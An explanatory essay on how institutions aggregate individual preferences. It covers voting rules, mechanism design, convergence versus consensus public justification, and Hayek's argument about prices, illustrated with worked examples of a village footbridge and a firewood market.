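# Can society coordinate without knowing each person's values? Individual preferences and their aggregation

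## What is the difference between understanding one person's values and combining many people's?

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' separate votes, preferences or judgements into one collective decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in the 18th century with their work on voting, and it took off in the 20th with the American economist Kenneth Arrow and others. Mechanism design, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz began around 1960, studies how to design voting procedures, auctions, contracts and other institutions that lead to good outcomes even when the designer does not know what the participants want.

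Both fields deal with combining what many people want, which is a different task from understanding what one person wants and why. A close friend may be good at understanding one person. An election official can count ten thousand ballots and announce the winner without learning why anyone voted as they did. Markets, auctions and the systems that assign pupils to schools work in much the same way, using purchases, bids and ranked lists that don't include people's reasons. Whether that is a strength or a defect depends on what those choices leave out about a person's values.

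### A footbridge for three neighbours

Marta, Owen and Ruth live on the same bank of a river. The village council can build a footbridge for 90 and would charge each of them 30. Marta has a sick parent on the far bank, and the bridge is worth 70 to her, meaning that she would pay at most 70 for it. Owen would use the bridge now and then, but people would walk past his bedroom window at night, so on balance it is worth 25 to him. Ruth would use it too, but she is thrifty and would pay no more than 25.

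After the charge of 30, Marta gains 40, and Owen and Ruth each lose 5. The bridge is worth 120 to the three of them together and costs 90, so the total gain is 30. But if the council holds a majority vote, the bridge loses two to one, even if everyone is honest and the count is correct, because Owen's mild objection counts as much as Marta's pressing need.

One reason the total matters, even if two people out of three would rather not have the bridge, is that the council could divide the cost differently. If Marta paid 42 and the others 24 each, the payments would still total 90, and everyone would be better off than without the bridge, with gains of 28, 1 and 1. This is why economists, where money can change hands, call an outcome efficient when it has the largest total value. But the sum counts a unit of money as equally important to all three neighbours. If Ruth were poor, losing 5 might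 hurt her far more than it would hurt Owen. Judging one person's gain to be larger or smaller than another person's loss is an interpersonal comparison, and some economists, including Arrow, have denied that such comparisons of utility mean anything.

### From reasons to a single vote

A value is a standard by which a person judges what matters, such as duty to family, quiet, or thrift. A reason is anything that explains why a person prefers one option to another. It may be a value, a belief (Owen expects the bridge to be noisy), or a circumstance (Marta's parent is ill). A preference is the resulting comparison between options, such as Owen's preference for no bridge over the bridge.

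In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) separates four uses of the word "prefer": enjoying one thing more than another, judging it better, favouring somebody (as in hiring), and merely choosing. He argues that preferences in economics are mostly, and should be, judgements of what is better after the person has weighed everything he or she thinks relevant. In his example, Margaret Thatcher might object to government health care on ideological grounds and still favour strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. She must settle that conflict before she has an overall ranking. Owen did something similar on a smaller scale, since his figure of 25 already includes both the shortcut and the noise.

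Formal models of choice usually start after this weighing is over. Franz Dietrich and Christian List try to include it in *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), where a person's motivating reasons and a "weighing relation" between combinations of reasons determine their preferences. Their companion paper, *Where do preferences come from?* (2013), bases preferences on the properties of the options that motivate the person, so preferences can change when new properties start to matter. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replied that decision analysts already have a standard tool for this, multi-attribute utility theory, which represents each option as a list of the properties a person cares about. He gives the example of a preference for coffee, which may come from the taste or from a craving for caffeine.

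So we can work out people's preferences from their reasons, but we can't reliably infer their reasons from their preferences. Owen and Ruth have the same preference, with the same figure of −5. A council that knew only this could not guess that rubber decking might win Owen over but would do nothing for Ruth, or that Marta's 70 would fall sharply if her parent moved to her side of the river. We need to know people's reasons to invent a better option or to predict what they will want when things change.

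Combining people's values loses their reasons first, and then other information. To see what else is lost, suppose the council could instead offer the neighbours a third option, a hand-pulled ferry that costs 30, or 10 each. It is quiet and cheap, but it stops at dusk, when Marta most needs to cross. It is worth 20 to Marta, 15 to Owen and 8 to Ruth, so their net gains are +10, +5 and −2.

| What the council learns | Marta | Owen | Ruth | Rule and result |
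|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | bridge +40, ferry +10, neither 0 | ferry +5, neither 0, bridge −5 | neither 0, ferry −2, bridge −5 | Largest total: the bridge, with +30 against +13 for the ferry |
| Rankings | bridge, ferry, neither | ferry, neither, bridge | neither, ferry, bridge | Majority vote on each pair: the ferry beats both alternatives two to one |
| Top choices | bridge | ferry | neither | Most first places: a three-way tie |

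The neighbours want the same things in every row, but the rule has to change from row to row because no one can add up numbers that the neighbours haven't reported.

A utility is a number that shows how strongly a person prefers an option, as well as where it ranks. The numbers in the table are sums of money, but decision theorists can also measure utility without money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces this method to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose Marta can choose between the ferry for certain and a gamble that gives her the bridge with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. If she is indifferent when *p* is one quarter, then the ferry is a quarter of the way from nothing to the bridge on her scale, as it is in the table (10 out of 40). We can compare the gaps between these numbers, as we can with degrees on a thermometer,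 but only with other gaps on Marta's scale. This leaves open whether a quarter of her scale outweighs the whole of Owen's.

A ranking shows which options a person prefers, but not by how much. Any numbers in the same order represent it equally well, so 40, 10 and 0 would describe Marta's ranking no better than 3, 2 and 1.

In the early 20th century Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings because nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to mental states, though most economists did not follow him that far. Pearce (2022), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks both moves were mistakes. To remove experience from the study of welfare, he wrote in an earlier paper, is "to kill the subject by cutting out its heart". He seems right if the aim is to find out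 whether the bridge would make the neighbours' lives go better, but his objection has much less force if the aim is to give each of them an equal say. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice says that relying only on rankings is easier to defend in a voting method than in a rule a planner uses to judge which state of society is best.

The last step reduces the ranking to a single vote or purchase. Owen's vote for the ferry shows his favourite but not how he ranks the other options. Similarly, if a private builder sold passes to the bridge for 30, Marta would buy one, and the builder would learn that a pass was worth at least 30 to her, but not whether it was worth 31 or 70.

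### What each procedure needs

A report is whatever a person tells the institution: a vote, a bid, a ranking, a purchase. Elicitation is the process of getting those reports. An aggregation rule then turns everyone's reports into one collective decision or ranking. In the simplest case, with two options, one can write a yes as 1 and a no as −1. Majority rule adds up the votes and follows the sign of the sum. For the bridge alone that gives

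1 − 1 − 1 = −1,

and the council does not build. The formula has no place for the sick parent, the noise or the thrift, and none for the 40 or the 5s either. Majority rule needs only the sign of each person's gain.

A weighted majority rule multiplies each vote by a number before adding. The Stanford entry reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010): total utility comes out highest when each person's weight is proportional to his or her stake, the difference in utility between the two outcomes. The neighbours' stakes are 40, 5 and 5, so the sum becomes

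40 × 1 + 5 × (−1) + 5 × (−1) = 30,

and the council builds. To reach the efficient decision, then, the council needs three numbers and no reasons at all. What the formula leaves out is where the numbers come from. Somebody has to find out that Marta's stake is eight times Owen's.

The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) summarises Hurwicz's definition of a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Here the messages are the neighbours' reports, and the outcome includes what each of them pays. The yes-or-no vote with equal charges is one mechanism. Another would let each neighbour name an amount, build the bridge if the amounts total at least 90, and charge people what they named. The neighbours have reason to make different reports under the two mechanisms, even though their values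 are the same.

### Three kinds of not knowing

People can mean at least three things when they say that an institution works "without knowing" what its members value.

They may mean that the council does not know anyone's reasons. It could still know everyone's preferences in full. If each neighbour filled in a form with their exact net gain from the bridge and the ferry, the council would have all the utilities in the table without knowing that anyone's parent was ill.

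Or they may mean that the council does not know people's full preferences. A yes-or-no vote is an extreme case of this, but there are good practical reasons to ask people for less than their full preferences. Ilya Segal, in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, points out that in an auction of many objects where bidders care about combinations, a full report would need a valuation for every possible bundle. With 20 objects, that is more than a million figures per bidder. He also describes an auction of one object between two people, in which the price rises from zero until one of them says "stop". If one says it immediately, the other gets the object without having said anything about its value.

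A council could know the reasons behind people's preferences without knowing the preferences themselves. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) imagines an energy authority that must choose gas, oil, coal or nuclear power for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares mainly about convenience and Bob about safety, but their rankings also depend on how much they care about the future. When they care little about it, Alice ranks gas first and nuclear power last, and Bob does the reverse. When they care a lot, Alice ranks nuclear power first because she expects it to become much easier to use, and Bob ranks it last because he worries about the waste. An authority that knew all about each option's convenience and safety would still not know which pair of rankings Alice and Bob had.

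The remaining meaning of "without knowing each person's values" is that the participants do not know one another's preferences. In Maskin's story, Alice and Bob do know each other's preferences, and only the authority does not. In an example on the Nobel Prize page, the participants do not know either. Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. In the footbridge example, the three neighbours might or might not know one another's preferences. If they have talked for years, they may know each other's views well while the council does not know them at all. If they were strangers who gave the council sealed letters, the council would know their views, but they would not know one another's.

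The difference matters for judging what a mechanism achieves. In *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler (2018) note that in one well-known family of mechanisms, which goes back to Maskin, each participant's report includes a precise description of everybody's preferences, including other people's. The designer can start out without knowing anyone's preferences, but the participants must already know one another's. That may be reasonable to ask of two consumers or three neighbours, but it would be absurd in a city.

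### Preferences as given and preferences as private

Arrow and Hurwicz made different assumptions about who knows what. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), asked whether there is an acceptable procedure for getting from "a set of known individual tastes" to a social decision. He treated voting and the market as two such procedures. Each person comes with a complete ranking of the possible states of society, and the ranking may rest on any standards the person thinks relevant: a snob might rank states by his own relative income, a believer in equality by how evenly incomes are spread. Arrow assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense that matters for welfare economics. Reasons and strength of preference are therefore both gone before his problem begins, and what remains is to find a rule for combining the rankings. (He proved that no rule can meet a short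 list of reasonable-looking conditions once there are three or more options.)

Hurwicz came to the subject through the dispute of the 1930s and 1940s over whether central planning could match the market. Postlewaite and Schmeidler write that much of this dispute was about whether a central system could uncover information dispersed among many people. Hurwicz distinguished the environment, which includes people's preferences and resources, from the mechanism that society applies to it. Knowledge of the environment starts out scattered. For example, a firm's manager knows what that firm can produce but not what other firms can, as Mount and Reiter wrote in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (1974), summarising the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 1972 Hurwicz added the requirement of incentive compatibility, which means roughly that people must have no reason to depart from the behaviour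 the mechanism relies on. Arrow called this an important condition in *Leonid Hurwicz* (2022), a tribute to his colleague.

In Arrow's framework, the neighbours' rankings are given, and the problem is how to combine them. In Hurwicz's, only Marta knows that the footbridge is worth 70 to her, so a council that wants to weight votes by stakes has to ask the neighbours for their figures. Owen, who would lose 5 if the bridge were built, could then stop it by claiming a stake of 40.

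## Why let people speak for themselves and leave the combining to institutions?

Owen could get away with his false claim because the council has only the figures the neighbours give it. The council could instead send an official to study each household and fill in its figures. There are at least four arguments against doing that, even if the official is honest and works for free. They rest on different premises, so someone who rejects one argument may still accept the others.

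### People know their own ends

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows far more about his or her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, and cares more about getting them right. Owen knows how lightly he sleeps. An official can measure the sound of footsteps under his window, but would have to ask him how much it bothers him. (This resembles Hayek's point about scattered economic knowledge.)

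The argument only requires Owen to be wrong about himself less often than the official would be. It is more convincing about ends than about means. An engineer may know more than Owen about the planks and foot traffic that determine whether the bridge will be noisy. Owen's figure of 25 mixes what he wants with what he expects to happen, and people can misjudge even what they want. That is a good reason for the council to show him the engineer's estimate before he reports, but it would justify overruling his report only if the official could tell which people had misjudged themselves, and by how much. Others can sometimes tell, as with a small child, but rarely for a whole village of adults.

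### People have authority over their own lives

Suppose the official knew that Owen would sleep soundly and come to love the bridge. Many people would still think that only Owen may say what he wants, because they believe the right to decide does not depend on deciding well. In the same way, a patient may refuse an operation that would help.

In *Public Reason and Diversity*, a collection of his essays, the philosopher Gerald Gaus bases a theory of rights on a similar idea. Rights spread moral authority among individuals and small groups, who can each run their own part of social life by their own standards. *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?* (Schultz-Bergin, 2021) illustrates this with three friends choosing a restaurant. Aly is a vegan, Barry wants meat, and Chris mostly wants company. At an Indian restaurant with a menu split between meat and vegan dishes, each friend can decide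 separately what to eat. They still have to agree on the restaurant, but not on whether Aly is right about animals.

Many decisions can't be divided so that each person chooses only for themselves. The village will either have a bridge or not, so Owen's vote also affects Marta's life. His authority over his own bedroom doesn't settle whether he also has a say over the path outside. The argument from authority therefore supports letting Owen report his own preferences, but it doesn't determine how much weight the council should give them against Marta's.

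### Privacy and the secret ballot

Before 1872, voters in British parliamentary elections declared their choices in public, and anyone could look them up afterwards. After the general election of 1868, some landlords in west Wales evicted tenants who had voted against the landlords' wishes. Britain then adopted the secret ballot, which the Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia had introduced in 1856. Each voter marks an official paper alone and puts it in a box with everyone else's, so landlords can no longer look up how their tenants voted.

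The premise is that people who fear punishment will report whatever is safest. Also asking for their reasons would increase the danger, since reasons can reveal a person's religion, debts or, in Marta's case, a parent's illness.

Secrecy works best when voters cannot give it up. If they could prove how they had voted, a landlord could demand the proof and a rich neighbour could buy it. Vote-buying can pass a project that costs more than it is worth, because the buyer has to compensate only enough people to make a majority. In the footbridge example, Marta stands to gain 40, so she could pay Owen 10 to vote yes, and the village would get a bridge worth more than it costs. But if the bridge were worth only 37 to her, she would gain 7 after the charge and could still pay Owen 6 to win the vote. The bridge would then be worth 87 to the three of them and cost 90, and Ruth would lose 5 with no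 compensation.

Mill strongly defended individual liberty but opposed the secret ballot. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that a vote is a power over other people, so voters should cast it in public, where spite and selfishness are harder to hide. He thought coercion by landlords had become the smaller danger, but the Welsh evictions seven years later are evidence against this. His argument is much better for legislators, because constituents can't hold them to account without knowing how they voted.

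### How far a mistake spreads

The remaining argument is that a mistake about one person's values does less damage when nobody relies on a central model of everyone's values. This is clearest with private purchases. If Ruth buys a pass for a privately built bridge and never uses it, she wastes only her own 30.

In a collective decision each mistake does affect the result, but many small ones may largely cancel out. Suppose 100 villagers report what a project is worth to them, and each is typically wrong by 5, some too high and some too low, independently of one another. The error in the total is then typically about

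5 × √100 = 50,

or half a unit per person. If the council instead uses a model that overestimates everyone's gain by 5, the error is

5 × 100 = 500.

The calculation depends on the villagers making independent mistakes. A misleading leaflet that reached every house could push all 100 reports in the same direction, and then asking people would work no better than the model. In a vote as close as 51 to 50, one person's mistake can decide the outcome for everybody.

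Gaus was similarly cautious about large-scale planning. According to *Jerry Gaus*, a tribute by Barrett, Gjesdal and other former students and colleagues, he argued that governing a complex society gets harder at larger scales and over longer periods. He concluded that a government should pursue particular goals only at a small scale, and at the largest scale should only set the "rules of the game". But a mistake in those rules affects everyone who lives under them, and people with conflicting values still have to agree on the rules.

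### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the philosopher John Rawls thought that free societies will always contain conflicting views about the meaning and purpose of life, and that only an oppressive state could impose a single one. He therefore looked for principles of justice that apply only to a society's main institutions and that people could accept from within different religious and moral outlooks.

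Rawls describes three people who accept the same basic liberties for different reasons. A religious believer accepts them because her faith teaches toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill derives them from a general moral theory. A third person supports them without relying on such a theory, because he thinks the political values they express normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls compares the shared principles to theorems that people can reach from different premises.

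Rawls distinguishes this overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it lacks the power to win. In the 16th century, both Catholics and Protestants believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other, it was because neither was strong enough to suppress the other. His test is whether a group would still support the principles if it became dominant. An observer who saw only that two groups were obeying the same law could not tell which kind of agreement they had. To predict what would happen after a shift in power, the observer would have to know their reasons.

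Rawls hoped that people who disagree about particular cases could agree on abstract principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, was more interested in how people who disagree about abstract principles often agree on particular cases. He called these "incompletely theorized agreements". For example, some people may support a law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might provide a medicine.

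Sunstein thinks this suits judges especially well, since they have many cases to decide, little time, and colleagues they must keep working with. They can agree on who wins and on a narrow explanation without settling the deeper theory. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he adds that if they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. He quotes Justice Stephen Breyer on why the US Sentencing Commission relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishments. Breyer said there were good arguments on opposing sides, and that anyone who asks friends to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserve will find that their lists differ.

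Agreements like these can break down when circumstances change. If biologists found that a rare beetle had no medical use and no effect on its ecosystem, only the people who believe in duties to nature would still have their original reason to protect it. Sunstein also describes cases where people agree on a principle but not on what it requires. Legislators may vote for "feasible" or "reasonable" regulation, for example, and leave the dispute over what that means to an agency that took no part in the agreement. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin has a more basic worry that agreement based on conflicting reasons may be weak evidence that a choice is good.

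### When is a law justified to everyone?

Because the state can force people to obey its laws, many philosophers think it owes each of them a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* expresses this as the public justification principle, which in slightly simplified form is:

A coercive law is justified to a public if and only if every member of that public has sufficient reason to endorse it, though their reasons may differ.

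Philosophers disagree about whether a law can be justified to different citizens by different reasons. Most hold consensus views, on which the law must rest on reasons that everyone shares, or can at least assess by shared standards. On the convergence view, which Gaus and Kevin Vallier developed, citizens' reasons may be quite different. The encyclopedia compares this to trade. If one person swaps apples for another's bananas, both can be better off by their own standards, even if neither knows why the other wanted the fruit.

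Convergence theorists set some limits on what counts as a reason. In *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, Billingham imagines Charles, who avoids pork because he accepts the authority of the Torah. Deborah doesn't accept that authority, but she can see that Charles has a reason, given his beliefs. This makes his reason *intelligible* to her, which is enough for many convergence theorists. The reason would be *accessible* only if everyone regarded it as justified for Charles by standards they all share. It would be *shareable* only if those standards made it a reason for everyone, including Deborah.

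Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, argues that the convergence view better respects individual liberty and the variety of people's values, while a requirement of shared reasons discriminates against many religious communities. Billingham explains that, under this requirement, citizens must offer public reasons for the laws they advocate and must not support a law if their only reasons are private. Convergence theorists drop both duties. Vallier adds that their approach emphasizes public deliberation less and institutional design more.

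But the principle requires *sufficient* reasons, and people's stated opinions don't settle whether they have them. Billingham explains in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* that Gaus and Vallier instead consider what each person would accept after learning easily available facts and correcting obvious errors. They call this moderate idealisation. A law passes if everyone, idealised in this way, would prefer it to having no law on the matter.

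Applying the test to the three neighbours does not require asking about their reasons. If everyone pays the same, it rejects both the bridge and the ferry, because Ruth would rather have neither. But it accepts the bridge if Marta pays 42 and the others pay 24 each, because all three then gain.

That changes if Ruth refuses the second plan because she wrongly believes the bridge will need expensive repairs every year. A convergence theorist would correct her mistake and might then disregard her refusal, but someone would first have to find out why she refused. So a council can't apply the convergence test just by counting votes, even though the test allows everyone to have different reasons.

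### Sincerity, assurance and the veto

The philosopher Jonathan Quong objects that convergence makes citizens insincere. Suppose Alf and Betty support the same law, each for a religious reason that the other thinks is false. Quong argues that Alf should support the law only if he believes it is justified to Betty. Alf can't believe this, since he thinks her only reason for the law is false, so Quong concludes that Alf manipulates her if he supports it anyway.

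Billingham replies that people can be justified in believing something false. Aristotle was justified, given what he knew, in thinking that the sun went round the earth. Similarly, Alf can sincerely think that Betty has good grounds for supporting the law, given her other beliefs. Billingham agrees that it would be manipulative for Alf to support the law if he knew that Betty was relying on false information and that the law could not really be justified to her. His reply seems to answer the charge of dishonesty well, because Alf never has to pretend that he shares Betty's reason. It is less likely to persuade someone who thinks that only true reasons can justify using force.

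Another worry is that people who want to act justly may do so only if they are confident that others will too. On one reading of Rawls, officials provide this assurance by defending their decisions with shared public reasons, and people who offered private reasons would not provide it. Thrasher and Vallier (2013), in *The Fragility of Consensus*, reply that this assurance is fragile because it relies on more consensus than modern democracies have. Kogelmann and Stich (2016), in *When Public Reason Fails Us*, add that talk of shared values is too easy to prove anything, since an official who plans to cheat can use the same words. They think that arguing from other people's diverse standpoints is a better signal because learning to speak to several groups in their own terms takes real effort.

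*Convergence's Democracy Problem* (2018) challenges this because representatives are under pressure from their constituents. A politician who addresses a religious group in its own terms may be making a demanding effort or may just be courting votes, and observers can't tell which. *The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis*, a formal analysis of what happens when enough people stop complying, finds that appeals to shared reasons fail completely to restore order, and that convergence does better but also has serious limits. Sudarshan (2023), in *Verbal Agreements and the Pressure of Instability against the Convergence Conception*, argues that merely verbal agreement is a further source of instability. On balance, lack of assurance looks like a problem for both views and gives little reason to prefer consensus. These arguments are theoretical, though, and in practice people also get assurance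 from courts, penalties and long experience of one another.

The veto is a more serious problem. On the convergence view, a law is not justified if even one citizen has conclusive reason to reject it, however many others want it. The philosopher David Enoch argues that in a diverse society somebody will have such a reason against every law, so the view leads to anarchy.

Schultz-Bergin answers that people can have sufficient reason to accept something they don't think best. Barry may say he will eat only at a steakhouse, but if he rejects the vegan restaurant, he also gives up an evening with his friends. Once he sees that, he may well decide to go. A restaurant that serves only exotic meats might still be worse for Aly than no dinner at all, so she has a real veto over it. Schultz-Bergin thinks nearly everyone has reason to prefer some system of basic rights to none, because it lets them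 pursue their own plans without constant conflict. He also considers Emily, who wants to make all her friends eat vegan food. Because she proposes to coerce them, she must justify her proposal to them, and any of them can block it.

This reply works better for basic rights than for taxes and welfare. Almost everyone would be badly off with no property law, but some people would prefer no welfare programme to any the state might offer. In *Public justification and the limits of state action*, Lister (2010) describes one response, treating redistribution as part of a system of property rights. If nobody can reasonably reject having such a system, opponents of redistribution may lose their veto. Vallier has argued more recently that even libertarians have no good reason to reject social insurance. *The welfare convergence dilemma* disputes this, partly because people differ in how much risk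 they are willing to bear, while a state scheme imposes much the same level of protection on everyone.

In a draft book chapter, Lister instead suggests applying the requirement of public justification to the reasons for a decision, not to the coercion itself. Officials should then disregard any reason that citizens reasonably reject, but the law can still pass on other grounds. That would remove the veto, but officials would again have to examine people's reasons, which the convergence view had seemed to make unnecessary.

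The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when no proposal passes. Gaus and others defend a presumption in favour of liberty, so the fallback is no law. That suits people who are comfortable without one. If Ruth vetoes the bridge, on this view nobody owes Marta a justification for leaving her unable to reach her parent at night.

### Choosing how to combine the reports

Even a unanimous preference for doing something can leave the council with a choice to make. Suppose it offers the neighbours two plans, both of which everyone prefers to doing nothing:

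| Plan | Payments by Marta, Owen and Ruth | Their gains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 42, 24, 24 | 28, 1, 1 | 30 |
| Ferry | 13, 11, 6 | 7, 4, 2 | 13 |

A majority vote selects the ferry, because Owen and Ruth both gain more from it. Adding up the gains selects the bridge instead. The council can't learn from the neighbours' reports whether to give equal weight to each person or to each unit of money.

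The council could also ask the neighbours to choose the decision rule. Schultz-Bergin notes that even a law acceptable to everyone isn't publicly justified if the rule that selected it was not. But the neighbours may disagree about the rule just as they disagree about the plans. They would then need another rule to settle that disagreement, and at some point somebody would simply have to choose one.

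Convergence theorists have the same difficulty with their own test. In an example of Billingham's, Becky and Colin both accept the test but disagree about whether a law on car exhausts passes it, because they make different assumptions about what a well-informed citizen would believe. Andy rejects the test and thinks a law is legitimate if it is morally right. The philosopher Steven Wall argues that if everyone must agree that a law passes, hardly any law will survive. If they don't have to agree, he argues, convergence theorists are imposing their own moral view on Andy, which is what they accuse him of doing to others.

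Billingham answers that they must treat their own account of justification as correct. They can respect people's values without deferring to people's beliefs about what makes a law legitimate. That position is reasonable but not neutral. When the council chooses between a majority vote and the largest total, it decides how much Marta's greater need will count, even if it doesn't have to decide whether Owen's quiet matters more than Marta's parent.

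## How do prices coordinate people who do not know one another's aims?

Many decisions, unlike the one about the footbridge, can be split up, so that Marta buys more bread and Owen more coal. People still compete for scarce things, since flour that goes to one baker cannot go to another. In a market they settle that competition through prices, without voting and without the baker ever learning what anyone else wanted the flour for.

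### Hayek and the price of tin

The best-known explanation of how prices coordinate people is in Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Economists usually took everyone's preferences and all the available resources as given, and looked for the best use of the resources. Hayek thought this was only an exercise in logic, and that a society's real problem is that no single person ever has all this information.

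Experts could collect some of the missing knowledge, such as scientific findings, but much of it concerns local and temporary circumstances. Hayek gave the example of a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty. He argued that officials can't gather this kind of knowledge as statistics because they would have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters. Circumstances also change every day, so the figures would be out of date by the time they reached the capital.

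So the people on the spot should decide. But the shipper knows little about the rest of the economy, where almost any event could affect what he ought to do. Hayek's answer was that the shipper only needs to know how much harder or easier each thing has become to get, compared with other things. He can learn this from prices without knowing about the events behind the change.

If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes, tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and its users economise. Hayek thought it very significant that these users don't need to know which of the two happened. Suppose one cannery could switch to glass jars for an extra 2 per case, and another for an extra 9. If the higher price of tin adds 4 to the cost of a case, the first cannery switches and the second keeps using tin. The firm that can save tin more cheaply does so, and nobody has to ask either firm for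 its figures. The first cannery's orders then push up the price of glass, so glass users economise too, without knowing anything about tin.

The cause of a price change can matter when people plan ahead, though. A cannery considering machinery for glass jars would like to know whether the mine has flooded for a month or run out of ore, and today's price may be the same in both cases. Contracts for future delivery help, but only because some traders have looked into the cause. Hayek claimed that only a handful of people among tens of thousands need to know the cause, which seems right for most everyday decisions. He never said that the adjustment was perfect, and he thought it worked less well when prices were rigid.

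### Four buyers and four sellers

Economists have since proved precise versions of the claim that prices reduce how much people need to know, but a small example is enough to show how one price can lead people to make the most valuable trades. Four villagers each want one load of firewood, and four others could each cut and deliver one. A buyer's value is the most they would pay, and a seller's cost is the least they would accept. Each person knows only their own figure.

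| Buyer | Value | Seller | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | Eva | 20 |
| Ben | 70 | Finn | 40 |
| Cara | 55 | Gus | 50 |
| Dev | 30 | Hana | 75 |

When two of them trade, their total gain is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only determines how they divide it. The largest total comes from three trades, with Ana, Ben and Cara buying from Eva, Finn and Gus:

(90 + 70 + 55) − (20 + 40 + 50) = 105.

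A fourth load would cost Hana 75 to supply and would be worth only 30 to Dev.

Suppose everyone has to trade at the same price. At 35, three people want to buy but only Eva wants to sell, and at 72, three want to sell but only Ana wants to buy. At any price between 50 and 55, three want to buy and three want to sell, and they are the same six people as in the best set of trades. Economists call any price in this range a competitive equilibrium price. At 52, for example, the buyers gain 38, 18 and 3 and the sellers gain 32, 12 and 2, for a total of 105. Each person only had to compare the price with his or her own figure.

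If the villagers instead pair off in private, Ana might pay Hana 80 and Dev might pay Eva 25, while Ben buys from Finn and Cara from Gus. All eight gain, and there are four trades instead of three. But the gains of 15, 10, 30 and 5 add up to only 60, or 57% of the possible 105. Economists call this percentage the market's efficiency. If Eva could see that Ana was about to pay 80, she would offer her wood for less, and Hana, who can't go below 75, would soon have to drop out.

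### Lange's answer

Hayek was arguing against central planning. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had claimed that planners who abolished the market in machines and materials would have no prices for them, and so couldn't tell which way of producing something was cheapest. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could have prices without private owners.

In Lange's scheme, people spend their incomes as they like and choose their own jobs. A planning board announces prices for the machines and materials that state firms use. It instructs managers to produce at the lowest possible cost and to expand until one more unit would cost as much as its price. The board raises a price when there is a shortage and lowers it when stocks pile up. A board that announced 35 for firewood would see two buyers go without, and at 72 it would see two unsold loads. By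 trial and error, it would reach a price between 50 and 55 without learning that Ana's value was 90. Lange thought planners could also improve on private markets by distributing income more equally and by counting costs that fall on outsiders.

So Lange's board doesn't need the mass of statistics that Hayek said no central office could collect. That objection applies to planners who issue quotas, but mostly not to Lange. Hayek's point about change is harder for Lange to answer. Firewood may be wet or dry, split or whole, and needed by Tuesday, and a board that sets one price a month for "firewood" will often fail to account for these differences.

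Lange also took the managers' costs as given. Gus can supply a load for 50 only because he has found a cheap way to do it, and a manager who keeps none of the savings has little reason to look for one. Al-Ubaydli and Boettke (2012), in *Markets as economizers of information*, write that Lange and his ally Abba Lerner had "in effect solved the problem of economic calculation by hypothesis". Their criticism is fair about the discovery of new methods, but less fair about consumers' preferences, which Lange's board did not need to know. In the 1960s Lange suggested that computers would make the trial and error much faster. That might help with the monthly price list, but it would not give managers more reason to experiment.

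### Markets in the laboratory

Checking whether a real market is efficient is hard because outsiders don't know the buyers' values or the sellers' costs. Experimenters therefore assign them. They might promise Ana 90 for any load she buys, so that she keeps the difference between 90 and the price. In 1948 the American economist Edward Chamberlin had people with assigned figures meet at random and haggle. Prices fluctuated, and the traders captured only part of the possible gain, as Gjerstad and Shachat recount in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. In 1962 Vernon Smith instead used a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers publicly announce bids and asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. Prices then moved quickly to the competitive equilibrium.

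Smith's 1982 paper *Markets as Economizers of Information*, reprinted as Smith (1991), gave the name "Hayek hypothesis" to the idea that traders who know only their own values can capture the gains from trade without anyone directing them. Smith compared the hypothesis with two older views: that markets are efficient only when there are so many traders that none can affect the price, and that traders must know supply and demand in advance. His survey of laboratory markets supported the Hayek hypothesis.

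Much more evidence comes from ordinary classes, where economics teachers in several countries ran 9,023 trading periods of double auctions on a teaching platform called MobLab between 2013 and 2017. In the most common set-up, five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to three units. On average, the students captured 81.5% of the possible gain. Their first prices were about 15% above equilibrium, and their final prices were 1.7% above it. Slightly under half of the lost gain came from trades like Dev's and Hana's, which displaced better ones, and the rest came from worthwhile trades that nobody made.

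The 81.5% figure is a little disappointing, since experimental economists informally count 90% as a large share. But most of the students were unpaid, and most classes stopped after one or two periods. The trend in the data suggests that more experienced groups would reach about 92%. Prices also differed little between countries, whereas offers in a two-person bargaining game on the same platform differed a lot. However, the sample may favour the theory, because teachers tend to choose set-ups in which it works well, and the data contain no markets of the kind where prices are known to settle more slowly.

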